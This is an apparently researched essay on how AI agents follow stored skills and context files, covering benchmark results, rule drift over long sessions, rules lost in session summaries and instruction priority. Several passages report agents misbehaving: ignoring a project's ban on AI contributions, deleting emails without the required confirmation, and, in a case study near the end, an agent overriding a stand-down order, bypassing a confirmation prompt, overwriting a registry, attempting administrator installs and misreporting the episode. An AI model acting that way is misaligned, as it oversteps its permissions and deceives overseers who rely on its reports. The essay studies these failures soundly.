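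An agent judges an instruction by what is in its context, so it can have good reasons for a change and still be wrong. In the revenue example, the agent couldn't see the import program. Some rules also exist to protect people regardless of the result. If an agent shares a patient's private information without permission, the patient has lost control of that information even if they receive the right scooter.

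Agents therefore need a way to raise doubts without acting on them. In the revenue example, the agent could have written $5,000 as instructed and noted in one sentence that the figure would be $4,500 after refunds. The accountant could then have replied that the import program handles refunds.

The right response depends on how clear the instruction is, whether anyone else relies on the result, and whether someone can undo a mistake. The table applies these criteria to the revenue skill.

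| Situation | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The skill leaves the method open | It doesn't specify a tool for adding up the orders | Choose one without comment |
| The text contains an obvious slip with only one sensible correction | The skill names `orders.csv`, but the only export is `Orders.csv` | Correct it and mention the change |
| The instruction is clear but looks mistaken, and following it does no lasting harm | Refunded orders count as revenue | Follow it and report the doubt |
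| The instruction is ambiguous, and the choice changes the result | Two exports cover October and their totals differ | Ask before writing the file |
| Following the instruction would clearly produce a false result, and nobody is there to answer | Prices now seem to be in cents | Stop before the import and report the problem |

An agent can safely use its own method without saying so only in the first row, where no instruction prescribes one. In the last row, the agent could save a corrected draft under another name, but it shouldn't put its own guess where the import program will collect it. The agent should be more cautious than the table suggests with rules about consent, money or safety. If such a rule seems wrong, it should ask the person responsible for the rule and wait for an answer.

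*KUPAS MASTER* (2026) builds a similar scheme into skills made from experts' knowledge. When information is missing, the agent asks for it and checks the situation again before continuing. If a check rejects an action, the agent may refer the matter to someone else, and the system logs the referral. The skill lists its stopping conditions and the unusual cases in which to pause or adjust the procedure. Experts, who know what happens outside the session, therefore make part of the judgement.

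Most agents that received a project's ban on AI contributions went ahead anyway, so agents can't yet be trusted to stop on their own. The finance team would be wise to have its import program reject a total that doesn't match the orders, as well as a column it doesn't recognise.

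## Whether following a stored procedure improves the result

Cherny's advice to say less assumes that a capable model does as well with its own method as with a prescribed one. Researchers mostly test this by giving an agent the same task with and without stored instructions and comparing how often it succeeds. The results depend heavily on what the instructions contain.

### Supplying knowledge and fixing a choice

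Some skills supply knowledge that the model lacks, such as how a hydrologist estimates flood risk. Others specify which of several reasonable options the model should choose, because other people or programs depend on the choice. For example, a skill might say to leave refunds in the revenue report. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* similarly distinguishes "capability uplift" skills, which help Claude do something it can't do reliably, from "encoded preference" skills, which arrange steps it can already do into a team's process. Anthropic expects that better models will no longer need some capability uplift skills, while an encoded preference skill stays useful as long as it matches how the team works.

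Task success is a good measure of the knowledge in a skill, because an agent that lacks that knowledge tends to fail. It measures the value of a choice in the skill only if the test expects that choice. Suppose a finance team's skill leaves returns in revenue, but a tester, like most accountants, expects the agent to subtract them. Asked for October's revenue, an agent that follows the skill reports $5,000 and fails, while one that ignores it reports $4,500 and passes. If the finance team had written the test, the results would be reversed.

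### The gain from hand-picked skills

The main evidence that skills improve results is *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026). The latest version has 87 tasks, each with skills that people wrote without seeing the task. The skills were allowed to teach a method for a class of problems but not to contain the answer to a particular one. Eighteen model-harness pairings attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without, and a program marked the results. With skills, the average pass rate rose 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every pairing improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points.

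| Field | Gain (points) | With skills | Without skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8% | 42.0% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 47.4% | 23.3% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 48.4% | 29.5% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 39.6% | 23.9% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3% | 19.1% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 53.0% | 40.5% | 14 |
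| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2% | 37.6% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 55.4% | 45.7% | 8 |

People often quote figures from an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 84 tasks. A post on the site of the technology publisher O'Reilly reports an average gain of 16.2 points for that version, with gains of 4.5 points in software and nearly 52 in healthcare. The latest version has no separate healthcare field, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that the benchmark's tasks and skills have changed between versions, so the two versions' figures are not comparable.

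Li and colleagues think skills help less with software tasks because models have already learned more about software in training. Skills helped most on tasks that needed a specialist method. In one task, agents had to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without the skill, they tried simple thresholds or the wrong statistical distribution and passed 1.9% of the time. The pass rate rose to 68.5% with the skill, which named the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and explained how to fit it.

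Some of the overall gain may come from skills specifying which option to choose, as well as supplying knowledge. Li and colleagues advise skill authors to concentrate on details that the grading program checks and an agent can't infer, such as an exact file format. These details raise the score by specifying which of several reasonable formats the test accepts. They are also useful in practice, since a company's import program can be just as strict.

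A typical public skill would probably help less than the skills tested. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the tested skills averaged 10.1 out of 12 on the team's quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills generally. The comparison measures the effect of having a skill available, whether or not the agent follows it. Han and colleagues found that a poorly followed skill can be worse than none.

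### When skills make the result worse

Thirteen of the 87 SkillsBench tasks had lower pass rates with skills, and the largest drop was 7.4 points. Each task had 54 runs with skills and 54 without, so 7.4 points is a difference of four runs, and chance could explain many of the thirteen drops.

Judging from the logs, a skill can make the result worse in several ways. Some skills prescribed a complicated method where a simple one would have worked, and others replaced a better approach the model would have chosen itself. A few had the agent use specialised software it couldn't debug. Li and colleagues recommend that a skill state when it doesn't apply and offer a simpler fallback.

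*SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) found bigger losses with public software skills. It started from 98 skills, and their effects ranged from a gain of 17.7 points to a loss of 17.0. The harmful skills led agents to copy the skill's template even where the task's instructions called for something else. This supports Cherny's warning about boxing the model in, at least for skills written for a different situation.

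### Skills that models write for themselves

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model could write its own skills. One agent inspected the task and wrote skills for it, under instructions not to solve it. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Model and harness | No skills | Self-written skills | Hand-picked skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
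| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8 to 12 points, but bad advice is probably not the main reason. In 10 of the 12 audited Codex and Gemini CLI runs, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. If most runs were like these, the content of the skills can't explain a drop of 11 points. In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes took up the whole run. On one task, the first agent converted a 3D model correctly but kept only a temporary copy because it had been told not to solve the task. The run ended before the second agent produced anything.

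The team's clearest example of bad advice is also doubtful. A self-written skill gave a 3D scan's units as millimetres, and the agents that followed it calculated a mass that was off by a factor of about a thousand. Ten days after these runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to accept millimetres as well.

An engineer cited in the O'Reilly post objects that skilled teams don't have a fresh agent write a skill and use it at once. The engineer argues that such an agent has learned nothing from doing the work, so this is like asking the model to think harder first. The engineer repeated the test with skills drawn from real debugging sessions and got much better results, though the post gives no figures.

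Other studies support the objection. In *SkillCommit* (2026), models wrote skills from worked cases, and a new version of a skill replaced the old one only if it passed a check. Skills written by GPT-5.4 raised the average accuracy of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, by 20.8 points over four tasks, and skills written by a larger Qwen model raised it by 26.3 points. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) found that skills extracted from experience helped on average but sometimes did harm. Neither the size of the model that wrote a skill nor how plausible the text looked reliably predicted how useful the skill was. *SkillFlow* (2026) reports that a wrong skill written early can keep lowering results on later tasks.

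The SkillsBench result is therefore a reason not to have a model write a skill before anyone has done the job. A skill based on finished work can be useful, but its author needs to test it, because reading it won't show whether it helps.

### Context files

The evidence for context files is weaker. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four models: Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, and Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code. The agents attempted 300 tasks from popular Python projects, which had no context files, and 138 from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written one. Each model also generated a context file using its harness's recommended command.

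Model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the popular projects and 2 points on the others, while developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, although developer-written files did significantly better than model-written ones. The increase in cost was clearer. Model-written files made a task 20–23% more expensive on average, and the published costs imply a rise of about 19% for developer-written files.

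The extra cost came partly from agents following the instructions. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with less than once in a hundred tasks otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. Most model-written files included an overview of the project's layout, but it did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

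Agents can therefore follow a context file without getting better results. But the tests for the 138 tasks were meant to pass any code that solved the problem, whatever tools or style the agent used, so a rule to use `uv` would be unlikely to raise the score even if a team depends on it. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out model-written files for now and limiting developer-written ones to requirements that the project's other documentation doesn't cover, such as unusual conventions. That recommendation agrees with Anthropic's decision to cut general advice, and it would still allow the line about refunds.

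Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, repeated the comparison with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The study had at most 17 tasks, so it would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents made design or coding errors that no fact about the project would have prevented.

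One context file did save time. It included a warning that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. Pass rates don't measure this kind of benefit, but the result comes from five tasks, and Khatri looked for the effect only after seeing the results.

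### Whether newer models still gain

In SkillsBench, newer models don't consistently gain less from skills than their predecessors. In the OpenHands harness, skills added 11.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 8.4 for Opus 4.8, but 16.8 for MiniMax M2.7 and 23.3 for its successor, M3. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) notes that several studies found larger relative gains for weaker models, but it treats this as a hypothesis because those studies used different harnesses and measured gains differently.

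A rerun of the benchmark in November 2026 found that some newer models still gain a great deal from skills. Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026) reports improvements of 21.0 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 17.6 for Grok 4.6. It lists gains for only ten of its 36 entries, in descending order, so these may be the largest. It reports a score of 61.6% with skills for Claude Fable 5.1, but no gain. Results also vary between testers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenHands, Vals AI found a gain of 21.2 points and Li and colleagues found 13.6, so a difference of a few points between generations is weak evidence of a real change.

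*SkillDuet* (2026) measured how much a fixed set of skills helped one model as it improved. The skills came from the model's early attempts at ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, on which the model then trained for 150 steps. The skills raised its success rate by 27.0 points during the first 50 steps and 9.6 during the next 50, then lowered it by 2.0 during the last 50. Training on the same tasks that a skill covers is about the fastest way for a model to stop needing it. General progress in models may not have the same effect on a skill about an unfamiliar file format.

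The usual test for an outdated skill is to run the task with and without it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, point out a flaw in this test. If A is the model's score with the skill and U its score without, the gain is

gain = A − U

A skill can produce no gain because the model already succeeds without it, or because the model fails even with it. Of the skills Wang and colleagues tested with Qwen3.6-27B, 82 had perfect scores with and without the skill, so they are redundant for that model. Another 18 scored zero both ways and need repair. Wang and colleagues would therefore retire a skill only if U is at least 0.8 and the skill improves another model's score on the same task, which shows that the task tests the skill.

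Applying this rule to SkillsBench removed 18 skills. Qwen's average score did not change detectably, whereas deleting every skill lowered it by 19.1 points. Only 17 of the 81 tasks used the 18 deleted skills, so the score on those tasks could still have fallen by up to about 11 points. Deleting 31 skills by a rule based on gain didn't detectably reduce the average score either. The main reason to prefer the new rule is therefore that it distinguishes redundant skills from broken ones.

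A skill that no longer helps one model may still help another. When Wang and colleagues applied their threshold to four models, the result differed between models for 37% of the skills. A team that uses several models has reason to repeat the test on each one before deleting a skill.

### Harness, access and memory

How much a skill helps also depends on the harness. In SkillsBench, skills raised Opus 4.7's pass rate by 18.2 points in Claude Code but 11.1 in OpenHands. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 gained about six and four points more, respectively, in their own companies' harnesses than in OpenHands. The way an agent gets its skills also matters. When Liu and colleagues had Claude search for skills and only general-purpose ones were available, it loaded a skill in only 16% of runs.

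SkillBuffBench is designed to measure these effects together by running every model in every harness, but Dong and colleagues have not yet reported results. Comparing runs where the agent is given a hand-picked skill with runs where it must choose from a library will show how much of a skill's value is lost when the agent has to find it.

Dong and colleagues will also run every condition with and without memory of earlier successful runs. An agent that remembers how it solved a task may no longer need the skill, so a test that doesn't control for memory could make the skill look more or less useful than it is. The full design has 3,168 runs but only four tasks, all in materials science and biology, so it will be better for comparing models and harnesses than for comparing kinds of work.

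### What a pass rate leaves out

Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues came closest to measuring knowledge and choices separately in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026). They generated about 1,000 tasks from 500 public skills and gave each run two scores out of 100. The goal score measures whether the agent produced a correct result, and the instruction score measures whether it followed the skill's preferences, such as its choice of library, naming rules and required steps. The table shows four of the 19 models.

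| Model | Goal score without skill | With skill | Instruction score without skill | With skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 59.8 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 96.5 | 56.5 | 79.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 43.6 | 75.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 89.3 | 92.0 | 48.7 | 60.1 |

Opus 4.8 hardly needed the skills to reach its goal score. But without them it missed about 40% of the marks for doing the work in the prescribed way, and with them it earned most of those marks.

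The instruction scores were bound to rise because the researchers drew the marking criteria from the skills themselves. All six researchers work at Tessl, which runs a registry of skills, and a single model, Sonnet 4.6, did the marking. The instruction score also partly measures knowledge. For example, one skill teaches the `hf` command, which replaced `huggingface-cli`, and an agent that doesn't know about the change writes an outdated script. Even so, the contrast explains how Anthropic could delete most of a prompt without lowering scores on coding tests, while a company's private rules are still worth keeping.

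Shaposhnikov and colleagues suggest removing a skill that makes a negligible difference, but this is safe only if the scores cover the choices that matter. Wang and colleagues exclude details such as a project's file names from their definition of what a skill teaches. That is sensible for finding out what a model knows, but a finance team's import program may look for a file named `revenue.csv`. A pass rate can also miss broken rules about consent, as in the patient-advocacy runs that reached the right outcome without permission. Before deleting a skill, its owner should run the task without it, check the log against any rules about how to do the work, and put the output through the program that uses it next.

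## Long sessions and competing instructions

Most tests of skills give an agent one task in a fresh session. In ordinary use, a session can run for hours, and a stored instruction shares the context with a system prompt, a project file and the user's later requests. The model may then stop following a rule it followed at first, either because the session has grown long or because another instruction conflicts with the rule.

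### Rules over 25 turns

Work on drift began with chatbots. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024) gave pairs of chatbots system prompts and had them talk to each other. Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers suggested that a model gives the system prompt less weight as the conversation gets longer.

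In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested whether long sessions reduce compliance with some kinds of rule more than others. In each session, the model helps to debug a web application. At the second turn it reads a policy file containing eight rules, much as an agent reads a skill. Three rules require every reply to include an opening "STATUS:", an incident number and a closing audit mark. The other five forbid bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". After 5 to 25 turns, the user asks for a full report on the incident, and a program checks the report against all eight rules.

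Gamage tested 12 models but has per-rule results for only four of them. The table shows the share of reports that followed a rule at turn 5 and at turn 25.

| Model | No bullet points | No code blocks | Incident number | Closing mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% → 20% | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 60% → 10% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% |
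| Nemotron Super 120B | 77% → 63% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 43% → 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less as a session goes on but keep following requirements, but the results support a narrower claim. In the leading example, Mistral's compliance with the ban on bullet points had fallen to 33% by turn 16. This was the only ban for which compliance fell steeply in more than one model. Compliance with the bans on headings, the first person and "however" never dropped below 87% in any model. Results for the requirements also varied by model. Qwen left out the closing mark in most of its reports at every depth, while Nemotron got better at including its required items as the session went on. Each figure comes from about 30 sessions, so small differences may be due to chance.

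For the other eight models, Gamage recorded only whether a report broke at least one rule. The share of reports that did was higher at turn 25 than at turn 5 in five of the models, and in Llama 3.3 70B it rose from 3% to 47%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini broke a rule in at least 87% of reports at every session length tested, so their rates had little room to rise.

Gamage's explanation is that the model has to suppress a habit in every reply to obey a prohibition, while the rule competes with a growing amount of other text. Another possible explanation is that the model copies its earlier replies, which provide examples of including an incident number but nothing to copy for leaving out bullet points. Gamage prefers the first explanation but concedes that the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

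One part of the experiment fits the first explanation poorly. When Gamage added the definitions of 20 cloud-computing tools to some sessions, about 10,000 tokens in all, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B broke more rules. Definitions of similar length about routine monitoring had 38% of that effect on Gemini and none on Llama. If only the amount of text mattered, both sets should have done as much harm. Report length may also help explain the bullet points, since a longer investigation gives the model more to report and a longer report has more places for a list. Gamage did not adjust for length.

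In the short tasks of Skill-Use, models followed prohibitions more reliably than required steps. Gamage's results suggest that this can reverse in a long session, at least for a prohibition that goes against a strong habit.

### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, dispute the idea that a model gets steadily worse as a conversation goes on. They compare the model under test with GPT-4.1, which serves as a reference for behaviour that keeps to the goal. At each turn, both models receive the same conversation and assign a probability to every possible next token. The drift at turn t is the distance between these two sets of probabilities:

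D(t) = KL(q(t) ‖ p(t))

Here q is the tested model, p is GPT-4.1, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they separate. Dongre and colleagues then describe how drift changes from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

Here g is the systematic change in drift, which depends on the current drift, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of a reminder, or zero if there is none. If g is positive when drift is low and negative when it is high, drift moves towards a level D* where the expected change is zero, and reminders lower that level.

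To estimate D*, they fit a straight line to the changes they observed:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t), so D* = −a / b

In one task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pressed for a chattier style. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which puts D* at 20.4. The line predicts that a drift of 25 will fall by 6.6 at the next turn and a drift of 15 will rise by 7.7. With reminders at turns 3 and 6, D* fell to 17.6. For Llama 3.1 70B, D* rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper describes the reduction as consistent.

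In a second test, the models played customers in τ-bench. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 cut average drift by 6–12%, and the average score from an AI judge rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

The fitted line is weak evidence that anything pulls drift back toward D*. If drift varied around a fixed average, with no connection between one turn and the next, an unusually high value would still tend to precede a lower one, and b would be about −1. Four of the six fitted values of b lie between −0.96 and −1.25. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, b was −2.44, which would make each departure from D* about 1.4 times as large at the next turn, in the opposite direction, so drift would never settle. The data show only that drift did not keep growing over eight turns.

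A model can stop drifting but keep breaking a rule, for example by emailing the revenue report every month. Dongre and colleagues measured how closely small, older models resembled GPT-4.1, while Gamage counted broken rules over as many as 25 turns, so both could be right.

Newer models keep to a goal better than older ones, at least when the earlier steps in their history followed it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents in a simulated stock market to maximise profit, then sent them news and messages urging them to cut emissions instead. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other recent models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with only minor lapses, but the older GPT-4o-mini did not. The researchers then had the recent models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini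 recovered reliably. This supports the idea that a model copies the behaviour in its history, so one uncorrected lapse can lead to more.

Gamage recommends repeating the prohibitions before a model reaches its "Safe Turn Depth", the turn at which it breaks the bullet-point rule half the time. This is about turn 11 for Mistral and turn 7 for Qwen. A 50% failure rate is a lenient threshold for safety. The paper also states that repetition restores compliance, but the experiment did not test this. Dongre and colleagues and work on summarised sessions provide better evidence for reminders.

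### Rules that vanish from summaries

In drift, the rule is still in the context. Once the harness has replaced older messages with a summary, it may be gone.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of the first message's rules were missing from later session summaries in the OpenCode harness. The agents had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. The first message set three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. Another model checked each summary for these rules. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though the harness's instructions for the summary called for "constraints, or preferences that should persist".

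The loss grows because each new summary draws on the last one, and nothing restores a lost rule. But part of the increase may be due to which models produced the later summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 lost 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51. The GPT models also went through 15 to 28 summaries per run at the lowest threshold, so they probably produced most of the later summaries.

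The loss of these rules would not have shown up in test scores, which hardly changed for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 whether OpenCode summarised early and often or late and rarely. An agent can recover its progress by reading its own files, but these rules weren't in any file. Salle and colleagues could not show that losing a rule led agents to break it, because the cheating in their runs began before the first summary.

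They also examined 269 instructions that users gave in 44 real Claude Code sessions before the sessions were summarized. The summaries kept 81% of the instructions. They lost 6% of those about what to build, compared with 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, the two kinds that make up most of a skill.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed agents acting on a summary of the session that left out a rule. They based their test on a February 2026 case in which an agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, although she had told it to confirm before acting. In the test, gpt-oss-120b was instructed to suggest emails to delete, but to delete none until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the summary. After the summary, when the user said something like "continue", it deleted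 emails in 30 of those sessions.

The summary lost the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (about 37%). It also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the rule. When the user repeated the rule straight after the summary, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so the missing rule was not the only problem. In one session, the summary had also changed the task to deleting promotional email, which would have misled the agent even with the rule restored.

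In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted a rule into long conversations and found that summaries kept only 17% of the rules on average. The summarisers were mostly small open models, and each rule appeared once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material. The 81% from real sessions is therefore a better guide to current coding agents. When the researchers cut the conversations to 10,000 tokens, summaries kept about 90% of the rules in one of the three settings. This suggests that summarising earlier would preserve more rules each time, though it would also mean summarising more often.

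Keeping the rules in a separate list worked much better. A small model read each of the user's messages and copied any lasting rule into the list, which the harness attached to the summary. The list held 90–95% of the rules. The tested model then chose the permitted action 93–96% of the time, compared with about 54% from the summary alone, close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two options.

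Both studies tested rules given with the task or in conversation. A skill or context file stays on disk, so a harness can reload it, as Claude Code does with recently used skills. If an accountant says in October "from now on, leave out the Leeds office", there is no file to reload that rule from, so the accountant should add it to the skill if it is meant to last.

### Which instruction should win

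Even if a model still follows a rule late in a long session, another instruction may contradict that rule. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish an order of priority for such conflicts.

The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec starts with root rules that nobody can override. System-level rules from OpenAI come next, followed by instructions from the application's developer, the user's requests, and guidelines, which are defaults that developers and users can change. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information unless someone with authority has told it to follow them.

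Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, names three parties Claude should take instructions from: Anthropic, the operator who deploys Claude and usually writes the system prompt, and the user. Claude should generally trust them in that order, though not rigidly, since an operator can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn it against their basic interests. Here too, Claude should treat instructions in documents and tool results as information rather than as commands.

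The rank of a stored instruction depends on how it arrives and who chose it. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, so the file ranks roughly with the user's earlier messages. A skill's body usually arrives as the result of a tool call, which has no authority except what it gets from the user who installed the skill or from a system prompt that tells the model to use skills. So if the accountant asks the agent to email October's report to Dana, the revenue skill's ban on email carries little weight, even if the finance director wrote it. The ban would outrank the request if the company had put it in the system prompt.

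Skill authors rarely specify which instruction to follow when two conflict. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026), a study of SKILL.md files, reports a figure of 1.3% for such guidance, compared with 49.2% for step-by-step instructions.

Models do not always follow the published orders of priority either. In another of their stock-market tests, Menon and colleagues put the profit goal in the system prompt and had the user ask for lower emissions instead. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with its reasoning mode off) nearly always abandoned the system prompt's goal.

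### The same kinds of rule in different places

In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested five places where a coding agent can receive a rule: the system prompt, a project file, the user's request, a tool description and a skill description. For the conflict test, they wrote four pairs of contradictory style rules. They put the two rules of a pair in different places, then swapped them in a fresh session, so that a preference for a rule would not be mistaken for a preference for a place. Nine models produced 889 runs in which one rule clearly prevailed over the other.

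The team summarised the results with a Bradley–Terry model, a method for ranking players from the outcomes of their matches. Each place gets a strength s, and the chance that a rule in place i beats one in place j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

The user's request has a strength of 0.60 and the skill description has a strength of −1.29. The difference of 1.89 gives an 87% chance that the model follows the user's request over the skill description when the two conflict. The last column of the table applies the same formula to the other places. The second column comes from a separate test of 12 models, in which the rules were not designed to conflict.

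| Place | Rules followed without a planned conflict | Average rank in conflicts | Chance of beating a skill description |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 73.6% | 2.22 | 87% |
| Project file | 79.1% | 2.22 | 87% |
| User's request | 54.5% | 2.22 | 87% |
| Tool description | 83.1% | 3.78 | 68% |
| Skill description | 78.6% | 4.56 | – |

Models followed rules in skill descriptions fairly often when no other instruction opposed them, but in a direct conflict they usually followed the other instruction. A skill can therefore do well in tests but fail once a user or a project file contradicts it. The second column doesn't isolate the effect of where a rule appears, because different places held different rules. For example, the user's requests contained only rules that went against models' default behavior.

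The three-way tie at the top conflicts with both companies' orders, which would put the system prompt above the user, and with the AGENTS.md convention, which puts the user above the file. But the conflicts tested were about style, and a model might reasonably treat a style rule in a system prompt as a default that the user may change. Only six of the nine models individually produced the full ranking, and all nine date from April 2026 or earlier.

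In the 12-model test, Huang and colleagues also ran the tasks without each rule, where they could, to see whether models would have done the same thing anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 followed 85.9% of all rules but 78.6% of those that opposed a default. Every model followed these rules less often than rules overall, by an average of 5.8 points. Since these rules made up about half of the total, models followed them roughly 12 points less often than the rest. The exact levels are uncertain, because GPT-5.2 helped decide 87% of the verdicts, and a second judge agreed with it on only 62% of a small sample. The conflict test avoided this problem by using fixed checks.

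Harness-IF comes closest to testing whether a model follows a skill or the user's request when the two conflict, but it used the skill's description rather than its body. The body is more detailed and enters the context later, so models might follow it more often. Few tests, if any, seem to have put the body of an opened skill in conflict with the user's request.

Skills can conflict with each other. A developer might have a personal skill for writing commit messages and another from the team, with some rules that conflict and many that don't. In one example from *One Skill Takes Over* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B had both skills in its context. It wrote the message entirely in the second skill's format and ignored the first, even the rules that didn't conflict. After Claude Opus 5.5 merged the two into a single skill that gave priority to the first, Qwen3-4B's output followed all ten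 rules that could be satisfied together.

In Claude Code, the agent often chooses between competing skills before it reads either procedure. The same paper cites a test in which installing a second skill for the same job took about one run in five away from the first, mostly because the agent never opened the first one. As *One Skill Too Many* (2026) points out, the agent has only a few hundred characters of description per skill to choose from, so it can pick a personal skill over a team rule without ever having read the rule.

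### The agent that installed 107 skills

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* describes in detail a conflict between instructions in a deployed system. A university laboratory ran six agents, including a main agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and an overseer based on Claude Opus 4.6. The main agent had standing instructions to ask first about "anything you're uncertain about" but also to "be resourceful before asking". Nothing specified which instruction took priority, and no rule covered installing software.

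The head of the laboratory asked both agents about a new developer tool. The main agent recommended installing it immediately. The overseer objected that nobody had examined its security or shown a need for it, and the head of the laboratory agreed to wait. The overseer then messaged the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the message.

Six hours later, the head of the laboratory forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked whether the agent had any insights from the day. The agent described a real configuration problem and presented the tool as the solution. The head of the laboratory replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent answered that it would install the tool "with your approval" and started installing it in the same turn.

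The first attempt stopped at a confirmation prompt, so the agent ran the command again with an option that skips the prompt. This installed 107 skills and overwrote the registry that listed the laboratory's own 17. The agent then installed a package for the whole machine, failed to set up a login, and tried to install more software as an administrator, which the system blocked. The head of the laboratory noticed twelve minutes after the exchange began and told the agent to stop, which it did. The overseer found the package the next day, but nobody found the 107 skills or the damaged registry until a fuller review days later.

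In the paper's interpretation, the forwarded thread led the agent to favour the order to be resourceful. When asked later, the agent gave a similar explanation, saying the benefits were so great that the tool "surely invalidates the previous 'stand down' order". But in its first report to the overseer, it had described the episode as an installation that failed because a component was missing.

Other explanations also fit. The agent was already inclined toward the tool before it received the thread, the word "continué" was ambiguous, and nothing prevented it from running the commands. The order to be resourceful was in its permanent configuration, while the ban was in a six-hour-old message from another agent, so the ban may have had less effect because of its age and where it appeared. A single case can't separate these causes. One of the paper's two authors also built the system and took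 part in the incident. Under any of these explanations, the paper's main recommendation holds. The system should block an action like this once someone has decided against it, because a message forbidding the action is only one part of the text that influences the model.

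## Wording, explicit defaults and file layout

A skill's author controls its text, but not how long a session runs or what else the user asks for. Model developers publish a good deal of advice on how to write that text. Researchers have tested some of that advice, mostly since May 2026, and found support for only part of it.

### What the model makers advise

The fullest official guide is Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices*. Anthropic tells authors to assume that Claude is already very smart and to include only what it doesn't know. How much to prescribe depends on how easily the job goes wrong. For a database migration, where only one sequence is safe, Anthropic would give the exact command and forbid any change to it. For a code review, it would give general directions. The more specific advice includes the following:

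- Give one default and name the exception. Anthropic's example names one tool for extracting text from PDFs and another for scanned pages, instead of offering a choice of four.
- Keep SKILL.md under 500 lines and link every other file directly from it. When one reference file points to another, Claude may preview only the first hundred lines of the second.
- Use the same term for the same thing throughout.
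- Turn a complex procedure into a checklist that Claude copies into its response and ticks off.
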